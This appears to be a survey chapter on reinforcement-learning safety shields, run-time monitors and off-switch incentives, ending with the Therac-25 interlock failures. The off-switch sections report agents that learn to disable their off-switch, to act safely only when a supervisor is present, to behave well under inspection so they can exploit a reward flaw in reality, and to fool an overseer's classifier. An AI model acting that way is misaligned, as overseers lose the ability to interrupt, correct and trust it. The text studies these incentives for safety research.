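The experiment has two agents, each with its own rewards and its own map. The conservative agent earns 30 points for an apple and 100 for winning by eating all its apples, and loses 100 for a defeat or a tie. It gets nothing for cutting off the other snake. The reckless agent earns only 10 for an apple but 100 for any win, and loses 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. This encourages it to get close to the other snake and make it crash.

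Each agent trained for 270,000 steps in four ways:

- without a shield
- with a shield that blocks moves with a collision risk above 1%
- with the same shield in an "informed" version, which also gives the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked action
- with an informed shield that blocks only moves with a risk above 50%

The informed shield penalizes the agent for every move it blocks, whether or not the agent proposed it. If the shield blocks two exits at a crossing, the agent receives a penalty for both, although the snake takes neither.

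During training, all the shielded agents earned more than the unshielded ones. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused training and ran the current policy for 1,000 games without a shield. In these games, however, the agents that had never had a shield collided least and earned most. Conservative agents trained with the strict informed shield collided far less than those trained with the uninformed one, but the permissive informed shield brought no such improvement. The advantage of training without a shield was even clearer for the reckless agent.

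The study shows the collision counts only as curves, but it gives exact results for the reckless agent at the end of training, again over 1,000 games:

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.1 | 96.0 |
| Shield, 1% | 698 | 906 | 39.1 | 93.3 |
| Informed shield, 1% | 776 | 919 | 60.3 | 97.5 |
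| Informed shield, 50% | 741 | 925 | 45.1 | 96.9 |

A snake loses if it collides or if its opponent finishes its apples first. With the 1% shield on, agents lost only in the second way. With the shield switched off, the agent from the second row won 208 fewer games, and the agent that had trained without a shield won 43 fewer. Collisions probably account for most of the difference.

With 1,000 games per test, luck can easily shift a win count by about 25. The gap of 94 wins between the unshielded agent and the best informed one is too large to be explained by luck, but the gap of 35 between the two informed agents could be luck. The table also includes only one policy for each kind of training, and another training run might have changed the ranking.

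### Why the penalties fell short

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the shield's penalty may come too far ahead of the danger. An unshielded agent loses 100 points when it crashes, whereas an informed shield penalises a move that could lead to a crash several steps later. This delay may make it harder for the agent to learn what the danger is.

If this were the main cause, the agents should have learned more from the permissive shield, because a move with a risk above 50% is usually close to a crash. Instead, the permissive shield did worse with the conservative agent and no better with the reckless one. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the permissive shield also penalises fewer moves and leaves many dangerous ones unmarked.

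Two other causes are plausible. First, a shielded agent has no experience of what follows a mistake. It receives a penalty for trying the blocked exit but never goes through it, so it can't practise escaping from the corridor beyond. Once the shield is off, one wrong turn can put the snake in a position unlike any it met in training.

The other explanation is that the agent can learn a strategy that is safe only with the shield on. All three shielded versions of the reckless agent concentrated on cutting off the other snake instead of collecting apples at a distance. That strategy earns a high reward as long as something prevents the collisions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the conservative agent got no reward for cutting off its opponent and still did worse after shielded training.

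The flat penalty may also have contributed. A 2% risk of losing 100 points is an expected loss of 2 points, but the strict shield deducts the full 100, as it does for a 90% risk. The agent therefore can't learn from the penalty which of two blocked exits is worse. The experiments don't separate these causes. One test would be to start some training games just after a wrong turn, with the shield off, and see whether the agent then copes better without it.

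### A steering filter in a driving simulator

The same reversal occurred with a continuous safety filter. In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) built a small neural network from a barrier function. It changes a car's steering when the car would otherwise come too close to an obstacle. They trained three PPO agents for 6,000 episodes each in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the obstacles were stationary pedestrians. They tested each agent on 200 drives with the filter on and 200 with it off. In a second set of tests, they moved the pedestrians by random amounts, typically a metre or two.

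| Training | Drives with a collision, filter off | Filter off, pedestrians moved | Filter on, either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians, no filter | 99.5% | 79.5% | 0.5% |
| Pedestrians, no filter | 8.5% | 34% | 0% |
| Pedestrians and filter | 44% | 60% | 0% |

Without the filter, the agent from the last row hit pedestrians about five times as often as the agent trained without one. Both lost 100 points for a collision, but the filtered agent almost never had one. The reward also included a term for staying away from obstacles, which may be why the filtered agent did better than the agent trained on an empty road. The reward did not deduct points for the filter's corrections.

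The unprotected agent collided thousands of times while acquiring its skill. Its collision rate fell from 80% to 47% during training, while the filtered agent had three collisions in all. Ferlez and colleagues attribute those three to differences between the simulated car and the simpler model the filter uses.

Moving the pedestrians quadrupled the unprotected agent's collisions, so a policy that has learned to avoid obstacles on its own may do so reliably only in familiar conditions. The change did not affect the results of the filter, which uses the car's current position relative to the obstacle.

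### 880 agents with and without run-time assurance

Aerospace engineers use the term run-time assurance for a monitor that overrides unsafe control actions. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to test whether agents come to depend on such a monitor, in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. The agents balanced a pendulum or docked a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from its target and has to come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s, while obeying a speed limit that is about 0.4 m/s at 100 m and falls as it gets closer.

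The researchers used ten random seeds for each combination of task, algorithm and monitor, and tested every final policy 100 times with the monitor on and off. The results below are for PPO, and the monitor is a predictive filter with a backup plan.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success, monitor on | Success, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
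| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the monitor, and that the random seed affects which ones do. Even in the two-dimensional task, some agents managed without it. The pendulum agents did not become dependent, probably because they already learn to obey the safety rule from the reward for staying upright. In docking, agents are rewarded for progress towards the target, which they can also make by approaching fast, until they crash.

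The penalty reduced dependence on the shield in both docking tasks but didn't remove it in two dimensions. The agent lost only 0.001 points per intervention and earned 1 point for docking, so an agent corrected at all 1,000 steps of an episode would lose as much as a successful docking earns. The study did not test other penalty sizes.

Another version stored the executed action in the learning record instead of the action the agent chose. In two-dimensional docking, agents trained this way also did worse with the monitor off, which agrees with PPO's quadrotor results under the same recording method.

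Training with no monitor and only a penalty for breaking the safety rule gave the best overall performance when agents were tested without the monitor. Training with a monitor and a penalty for its interventions came second overall, but often did better with PPO. Dependence on the monitor was less common with SAC, the off-policy algorithm in the study.

Results also depended on the type of monitor, and were best with monitors that used a safe set defined in advance and switched to a backup controller at the last moment. Barrier filters correct the agent earlier and more gently, but Hamilton and colleagues think this restricts exploration and produces more repetitive training data. Gentler correction could therefore make training less effective.

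### Removing the shield gradually

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) combines penalties with blocking by a human overseer, who can't watch an agent forever. The agent's learning record resembles that of an agent trained with an informed shield, so the Snake results are a reason for caution about removing the overseer as soon as training ends. A computed shield may also be worth removing if it is too restrictive and occasional violations are tolerable.

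Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, compared two ways of doing this. Their agents learned six grid tasks, such as evading a faster robot or crossing a maze of traps, with incomplete information about their surroundings. The shield was a mask and gave no penalties. After 1,000 episodes, the researchers either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability *p* that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The agents kept learning in the meantime. These are the violations over 5,000 episodes, with at most one per episode, averaged across the tasks:

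| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

Even after the shield was suddenly removed, the agents ended up with about half as many violations as those that had never had one. This is the opposite of the Snake result, for two likely reasons. First, these agents could learn from their mistakes after the removal, while the Snake policies were tested without further training. Second, the unshielded agents had trouble learning the tasks. In the maze, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps without a shield, but reaches the exit in about 47 steps with one. The shielded agents had found the reward before they had to avoid the traps without a shield. In Snake, an agent could learn the game without one.

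Gradual removal may have worked so much better because most episodes still ended without a violation, so the agent kept collecting rewards while it learned from occasional failures. Suppose an agent would choose a forbidden action on 10% of steps, and each one ends the episode in a violation. If the shield is removed at once, the chance of a violation within 20 steps is 88%. If the shield still acts on 95% of steps, the chance is about 10%. The violation count during learning was low partly because the shield was still acting, but the five violations after learning suggest that the agents had learned to avoid the forbidden actions themselves.

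Removing the shield gradually is unsuitable where a single violation is unacceptable, because the agent learns from the violations the shield doesn't block. Carr and colleagues also report these counts for only one algorithm, a basic policy-gradient method called REINFORCE.

A shield can be leaky from the start instead. Kim, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired*, trained a four-legged robot with a shield that reduces the probability of unsafe steps by an adjustable factor. When the shield blocked these steps completely, training failed to converge. When it cut their probability to a tenth, the trained robot completed 96% of its simulated test walks without a collision with ideal sensors, but only 68% with noisy ones. Halving the probability worked better with noisy sensors, at 84%. The full shield was on in all these tests,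 so they don't measure how much the robot depended on it.

### A humanoid robot without its filter

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, set out to train a policy that doesn't need its filter. A humanoid robot has little computing time to spare, and noisy sensors make it hard for a filter to determine the robot's exact state. Yang and colleagues therefore use a barrier filter only during training, in simulation, and combine it with a penalty for proposals that break the barrier condition. In their navigation task, the penalty is

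$$100\left[\max\!\Big(0,\,-\alpha h-\frac{dh}{dt}\Big)+1-e^{-\lVert v_{\text{policy}}-v_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2/0.5^2}\right],$$

where *h* is the distance to the nearest obstacle, *dh*/*dt* is its rate of change under the policy's proposal, *v*_policy is the proposed velocity and *v*_safe is the filter's correction. Suppose α is 1 and the agent is one metre from an obstacle, so that it may approach at up to 1 m/s. Proposing 1.1 m/s costs about 14 points, and proposing 1.5 m/s costs about 113. The penalty thus depends on how far the proposal is from a safe one, unlike the flat 100 points in Snake.

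The researchers trained four agents to reach a goal among obstacles on a plane and tested them in 1,000 random layouts. All four also lost a point for an actual collision.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Barrier penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

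The agent trained with only the filter was nearly perfect with the filter on, but with it off, it did worse than the agent trained with neither the filter nor the barrier penalty. Most of the difference between agents came from the penalty. Agents trained with it succeeded in about 92% of layouts whether or not they had also trained with a filter, and the gap of 0.8 percentage points is small enough to be chance. The filter mainly prevented violations during training and sped up learning. It may also have made the policy more robust, since with random disturbances in the agent's motion, the combined method succeeded in 91.7% of layouts and the penalty alone in 87.6%.

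In this experiment, the filter and the penalty use the same barrier function, whereas in the lava and patrol tests the shield had a full model and the penalised agent did not. Adding the barrier function to the penalty raised success without the filter from 51.4% to 91.9%, so part of the advantage that earlier studies found for shields may have come from the model rather than from blocking unsafe actions.

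An ablation in *Learning When to Act* (2026) disables the override and its penalty together, so it can't separate their effects. The agents try to keep a system stable with as few control updates as possible. With both disabled, the average interval between updates on a cart-and-pole task fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds.

Yang and colleagues then put policies trained with both filter and penalty on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when its commands directed it into them. It also climbed stairs with 30 cm steps, on which a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled. These demonstrations show that the approach can work on real hardware, but the paper doesn't report how many trials were run, so readers can't estimate a failure rate. The robot tests also didn't include a policy trained with the penalty alone, so they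 don't show whether training needed the filter. The paper's proof applies to the filter in a simulation with small time steps and doesn't cover the policy after the filter is removed.

### Which training conditions reduce dependence

Blocking unsafe actions without penalising them is the least promising way to prepare an agent for the shield's removal. In Snake, the driving simulator and the navigation task, it produced policies that did worse without the shield than policies trained without enforcement. It did no harm on the pendulum, where the task reward already favours safe behaviour, and it helped in the grid tasks, where unshielded agents could hardly learn. Recording the executed action does not fix the problem, at least for PPO.

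Penalising interventions usually helps, but by very different amounts. It raised the reckless snake's unshielded wins from 698 to 776 at best, while success in the navigation task more than doubled. This may be because a penalty that grows with the size of the error teaches more than a flat one. But the tasks also differ, since the snake faces a moving opponent and the navigation agent faces fixed obstacles. Both kinds of penalty would need to be tested on the same task to tell whether the penalty explains the difference.

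The agents also benefit from some experience without full protection. The fading shield reduced violations the most, although only one study tested it, and agents trained entirely on penalties generally did well without a shield. This experience does little harm in a simulator, where engineers can combine a filter with penalties, fade the filter out and continue training. On a physical machine, the violations would be real, which is a good reason to leave the shield on.

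None of these methods replaces the shield's guarantee. The best unfiltered navigation policy failed in 73 of 1,000 layouts, compared with 10 when the filter was on. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one run in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 test runs without a failure. Even that result would apply only to the conditions they tested, and in the driving simulator, moving the pedestrians slightly changed the outcome.

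## What an off-switch teaches an agent in a grid world

A shield that blocks an action leaves the reward as it was, so it might seem to leave the agent's preferences alone too. That depends on what "preferences" means:

- The reward function is the designer's definition of success. Blocking or replacing an action doesn't change it, though a penalty for each correction does.
- The learned values are the agent's estimates of how much reward follows each action. Blocking changes the data the agent learns from, so it can change these estimates.
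- The free behaviour is what the agent does with nothing to stop it. It depends on the learned values and on whether training prepared the agent for the situations it now meets.

In Snake, the uninformed shield did not change the reward function, but agents that trained with it collided more once the shield was off. Those agents could not affect the shield. If an agent can reach its own off-switch, training may also give it a reason to disable the switch.

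### When the executed action is not the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this problem with a modified-action MDP. It is an ordinary MDP with one extra function,

$$P_A(a\mid \pi,s),$$

the probability that the environment receives action *a* in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, this is simply the policy's own probability, π(*a* | *s*). With an action mask, it is the masked probability. The function can also describe a worn motor, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act.

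Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent might work against such a mechanism. The agent can steer towards states where the mechanism interferes less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off-switch. They call this an adversarial state incentive. Or it can shape its policy so that the mechanism doesn't react, for example by looking harmless under inspection, which they call an adversarial policy incentive.

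Either can happen without the agent observing the mechanism. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which reanalyses the model, makes clear that each decision depends on the state, not on the result of the modification. The mechanism can still influence the policy through training by affecting which rewards the agent receives.

### What four algorithms learn about an interruption

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal at the end of a corridor. Half the time, a supervisor uses an off-switch to stop the agent in the corridor, and the episode ends with no reward. The agent can disable the switch first, which reduces its reward by 0.1. In the corridor, it can choose "go", which earns 1, or "wait", which earns 0. An interruption replaces "go" with "wait".

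Q-learning moves its estimate for each executed action towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where *r* is the reward, *s'* is the next state and *Q* is the current estimate. The maximum counts the best action in the next state, whether or not the agent gets to execute it. The best action in the corridor is "go", so Q-learning compares 1 with 0.9 and walks on. It never corrects this choice, although it earns only 0.5 on average and could earn 0.9.

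Sarsa, another standard algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of a particular next action. When a supervisor can override the agent, that next action could be either the one the policy picks or the one the environment receives. Langlois and Everitt call these two versions Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa, respectively. Their fourth method, evolution strategies, tries variations of the whole policy and keeps those that earn the most total reward.

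| Algorithm | What it optimises in the limit | Value of the direct path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reward in the task without interruptions | 1 | Walks on |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reward in the task without interruptions | 1 | Walks on |
| Empirical Sarsa | Values that count later interruptions but not one at the current step | 0.5 | Disables the switch |
| Evolution strategies | Reward actually received, interruptions included | 0.5 | Disables the switch |

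An agent that accounts for interruptions would disable this switch whenever the chance of an interruption exceeds 10%.

Langlois and Everitt prove the results in the first two rows assuming that the environment keeps receiving every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, and Langlois and Everitt construct an environment where none exists. In that environment, a supervisor overrides one action only if the policy chooses it with probability 1. The override makes the action a bad choice, but once the probability drops below 1, the override stops and the action is the best one again.

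These results also depend on which action the learning record stores. With the naive record, which stores the chosen action, half of the agent's entries for "go" have a reward of 0. The estimate for "go" therefore falls to 0.5, and Q-learning disables the switch as well.

### The off-switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* contains a version of the corridor in which an agent crosses a warehouse. The agent earns 50 points at the goal and loses 1 point per step, for at most 100 steps. On one tile, it has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held there until the episode ends, for a total of −100 points. The direct route therefore averages less than (50 − 100)/2 = −25 points. Pressing a button off the direct route takes a few extra steps but disables the interruptions, so it earns the most reward.

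The designers want the agent to leave the button alone. They score the agent with a second measure, hidden from it, that counts only uninterrupted episodes. On that measure, the detour to the button wastes steps.

The researchers tested two deep-learning agents on this task. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an extension of deep Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions, but only after the researchers changed its code so that it learned from the executed action instead of the proposed one.

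In a second grid world, the agent walks towards gold worth 50 points, with a flask of whisky worth 5 on the way. If it drinks, a random move replaces its choice 90% of the time. With four directions, it then moves in the direction it chose on 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 32.5% of its steps. The desired behaviour is to walk around the flask.

Here the results were reversed. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning values the gold as if the agent could still walk straight to it, so drinking seems to add 5 points with no downside. When the researchers replaced its update with Sarsa's, it learned to avoid the whisky. To get Rainbow to keep drinking, they also had to switch off a standard part of it that learns from several consecutive steps at once. With three-step learning, the agent soon avoided the whisky. An ordinary Rainbow agent therefore can't be relied on to ignore interruptions, even though it is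 derived from Q-learning.

Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests with small tables of values instead of neural networks, and with a smaller whisky grid in which the drunken moves tend to lead away from the gold. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores the interruptions. Virtual Sarsa's result on the off-switch was less stable than the others, and individual runs alternated between disabling the switch and leaving it alone during training.

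No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both worlds. In each, something other than the agent selects some of the actions, and an algorithm either accounts for this in both worlds or in neither. The designers want the agent to ignore the supervisor but account for its own drunkenness, and the rewards don't distinguish between the two cases.

The designer can distinguish the two cases by choosing which action to store for learning. For the off-switch, the designer stores the executed action, so Q-learning treats the interruption as external to the task. For the whisky, the designer stores the action the agent proposed. Q-learning then learns from cases where a drunken agent tries to go right and often ends up somewhere else, so the agent learns to stay sober. This works only if the modification depends only on the state and the policy's choice there, which rules out a supervisor who examines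 what the policy would do in other states.

### Looking harmless under inspection

Langlois and Everitt built a third environment with such a supervisor. The agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and with 10% probability it gets the opposite of its choice. It can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. In the simulation, the agent gets 0 points for completing the task properly and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, it gets 2 and 3 points respectively. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

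All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards in the last column follow from the payoffs:

| Policy | Chosen setting | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
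| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in the simulation so that it can exploit the flaw in reality, but they needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other algorithms. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervisor by choosing the simulation, where no one would stop it.

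Q-learning earned the least because it kept attempting the exploit and the supervisor kept aborting the task. Langlois and Everitt argue that this may be the most desirable result, since it makes the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

### The conditions for safe interruptibility

The theory behind these tests comes from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a human has to switch it off and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going out is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in, even though the outdoor work is more important and the human didn't mean to discourage it.

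Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't affect what it eventually learns. In the limit, it must behave as well as if no one would ever interrupt it again. Their approach treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy instead of an event in its environment. They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under these main conditions:

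- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent keeps trying every action in every state, while the share of random actions falls towards zero.
- The interruption sometimes fails to take effect. The probability that it works must stay below 1 during learning but rise towards 1.

Ordinary Sarsa doesn't qualify, but a modified version such as Virtual Sarsa, which uses the policy's own next action, does. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that no computer could run, which learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning at the same time.

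The third condition is a problem for a shield. One schedule in the proof lets the interruption fail with probability *c*/log *t* at step *t*, where *c* is a constant of at most 1. With *c* = 1, the off-switch would fail about once in 14 presses after a million steps and once in 21 after a billion. A smaller *c* makes failures rarer, but the agent then tries the interrupted actions less often and learns about them more slowly. A shield that must prevent every collision can't follow such a schedule.

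If the supervisor stops the agent in the corridor every time, even Q-learning can learn to disable the switch. The agent never executes "go" there, so its estimate for "go" keeps its starting value. If that value is 0, the agent treats the corridor as worthless and disables the switch to earn 0.9. If it is 2, the agent keeps walking into the corridor forever. The theorem covers neither case. A neural network's estimate would instead depend on what it had learned in similar states.

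### Tests with neural networks and policy gradients

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Most of the shielding experiments used policy-gradient algorithms, such as PPO, which belong to this family.

A small test by Langlois and Everitt suggests that such algorithms may neither ignore modifications nor adapt to them well. Three actions give rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the mechanism favours actions to which the policy gives low probability. Evolution strategies learned to give most of the probability to the worst action and averaged a reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa kept choosing the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, split its probability about equally between the best and the middle action and averaged −0.54.

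An override also removes part of the training signal. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows with a short derivation that a step contributes nothing to the policy gradient if a fixed outside policy selects its action. The policy can therefore remain unreliable in the states that often trigger an override.

Interruptions still affect what the agent learns, because the steps before an override get credit or blame for the total reward that follows. If half of all trips through the corridor end with no reward, the gradient favours the detour to the button, even though the overridden steps themselves don't update the policy. This matches A2C's behaviour in the warehouse.

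*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent gets control back. A simulated drone flies to a destination among other aircraft whose positions it only partly knows. Its network has a memory that summarises what it has observed. A supervisor occasionally takes over the steering, usually for 10 or 20 steps in the main tests. During a takeover, the network keeps proposing actions and updating its memory, but training gives those proposals no credit or blame for the result.

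The researchers compared pairs of flights with the same starting conditions, one with an interruption and one without. Interruptions increased the risk of a collision after the supervisor handed back control, and left less usable information about the task in the network's memory. Both flights used the same policy, so free behaviour changed even though the reward function and the trained network did not. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the altered memory leads to different actions, which lead to different observations, which alter the memory further.

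They then designed networks that receive two extra inputs: the action the network last proposed and a signal that shows whether a supervisor replaced it. The best design reduced collisions after interruptions by 74% and mission failures caused by interruptions by 69%, compared with an ordinary network with memory also trained with interruptions. It did no worse on uninterrupted flights. But the training schedule set the time of each interruption in advance, so the drone couldn't cause or prevent one. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the extra information would help an agent work against its supervisor.

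### Ignoring the block or learning to avoid it

An agent that ignores its shield has no reason to disable it or hide from it, but it also doesn't learn to be cautious. The delivery robot from the first section shows both effects. Its shield blocks a shortcut with a reward of 1.5 and allows a long route with a reward of 1. Suppose the robot can now switch the shield off, which reduces its reward by 0.1, and that collisions carry no penalty.

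| Agent | Long route, shield on | Shortcut, shield on | Shortcut, shield off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the shield | 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | Leaves the shield on and proposes the shortcut on every trip |
| Accounts for the shield | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | Switches the shield off |
| Accounts for it and loses 0.5 per correction | 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | Switches the shield off |
| Accounts for it and loses 30 per collision | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | Leaves the shield on |

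In the third row, the penalty for corrections would stop the robot from proposing the shortcut if it couldn't reach the switch, but it doesn't make switching the shield off less attractive. In the corridor, where the agent can't avoid interruptions by choosing a different action, such a penalty strengthens the incentive to disable the switch. If each interruption carries a penalty of 0.5, the direct path is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while disabling the switch is still worth 0.9.

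Penalizing the harm itself removes the motive, as the fourth row shows, because the expected penalty for collisions is greater than the gain from the shortcut. But a shield that prevents every collision also prevents the robot from learning that penalty from experience, so the designer has to supply it from a model or a simulator.

There is some evidence that agents learn to avoid the enforcement instead of the harm. In *Trial without Error*, a program that had learned to imitate a human overseer blocked the agent's actions. Langlois and Everitt report that the agent learned to produce inputs that deceived this program. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a task in which the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut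 whenever the supervisor was absent.

The designer can also penalise tampering directly. In the corridor, a penalty above 0.4 for disabling the switch makes the direct path the better choice, even for an agent that accounts for interruptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests teaching agents that disabling any interruption mechanism is bad. But a penalty for pressing one button doesn't cover tampering the designer didn't foresee, such as blocking the supervisor's view.

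Philosophers debate the same issue in more general terms. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under its assumptions, an agent that expects a better outcome if it stays on will try to prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of its actions, not whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad points out that some natural solutions reject this assumption, as a penalty for tampering does. He also argues that technical solutions tend to reduce performance considerably. In the corridor, leaving the switch alone lowers the average reward from 0.9 to 0.5.

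Arbital's *Utility indifference* argues that an agent that understands how being switched off would affect its goals will resist by default. This is compatible with Orseau and Armstrong's proof that their idealised agent, which plans ahead, doesn't learn to resist. The proof applies to an agent that evaluates its plans as if it will always be free to carry them out. An agent that includes the off-switch in its model of the world, and plans for the possibility that someone will use it, isn't covered by the proof and has the same motive as the agent that compares 0.5 with 0.9.

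## Interlocks in radiotherapy machines and process plants

The agents in the off-switch experiments could reach the switch, but engineers in industry try to put the mechanism that stops a machine where its controller can't reach it. An interlock is a separate device that stops a machine, or keeps it from starting, when a limit is passed, regardless of what the controller does. For example, the door switch on a microwave oven cuts the power when the door opens, even if the timer is still running.

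*Control systems*, guidance on hazardous plants from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes interlocks from trips. An interlock prevents an action that could start a hazard and permits it again when conditions allow. A trip detects that the plant has left its safe limits and returns it to a safe state, and it should normally stay in force until someone resets it. Most shields resemble interlocks because they check each action separately and return control to the agent immediately.

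### Two radiotherapy machines with the same fault

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 were radiotherapy machines from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which developed the Therac-20 with a French partner. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs their history from lawsuits and regulators' files.

Both machines could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. In the Therac-25's electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam with about 100 times the current hit a target that converted it to X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter then evened them out. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, the patient received a massive overdose.

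The Therac-20 was based on an older machine that could run without a computer, and kept that machine's safety hardware. Independent circuits monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded the rest of the machine. For the Therac-25, AECL chose not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied more on software, including some routines from the Therac-20.

Both programs shared one fault. The Therac-25 took about eight seconds to set its bending magnets after the operator entered the treatment mode. If the operator typed X for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to E for electrons within those eight seconds, the screen showed the correction and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

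A Therac-20 at the University of Chicago had the same fault as the Therac-25. Its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week when a new class of students started using the machine, then stopped for months. After the Therac-25 accidents, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, traced the problem to the students' unusual ways of editing the prescription. The protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so the fault had never hurt anyone.

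### Six overdoses

AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, and six patients received massive overdoses. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads; the rad was the unit of absorbed radiation used at the time.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
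| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but much lower than in 1987 | Minor disability and scarring |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 when AECL reproduced the fault | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications |

Investigators tied only the two Tyler accidents to the fault that the machines shared. In the first, the operator corrected an X to an E and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", and its display showed 6 units of radiation delivered out of 202. This reading was too low because the beam had overwhelmed the dose detectors. The software treated the problem as a minor pause, so the operator could resume with a single key, and she did. Such pauses were routine, and a therapist at another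 clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

Three weeks later, the same operator made the same correction with another patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could reproduce the message at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

The second Yakima accident had a different cause. The software skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter was at zero. Each pass through a setup routine raised the counter by one, but its maximum was 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. The operator gave the "set" command when the counter was at zero, and the beam came on with neither the target nor the spreading magnets in place.

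Nobody established the causes of the first three accidents. AECL blamed the one in Hamilton on a position switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It claimed that its repair had cut the hazard rate by a factor of at least 100,000. Leveson and Turner think a software error was more likely. In autumn 1985, a consultant and the Canadian radiation regulator asked for an independent check of the turntable's position. AECL did not add one at the time, and four more accidents followed. A position check alone might not have prevented the two in Tyler, where the beam settings were wrong for the turntable's position.

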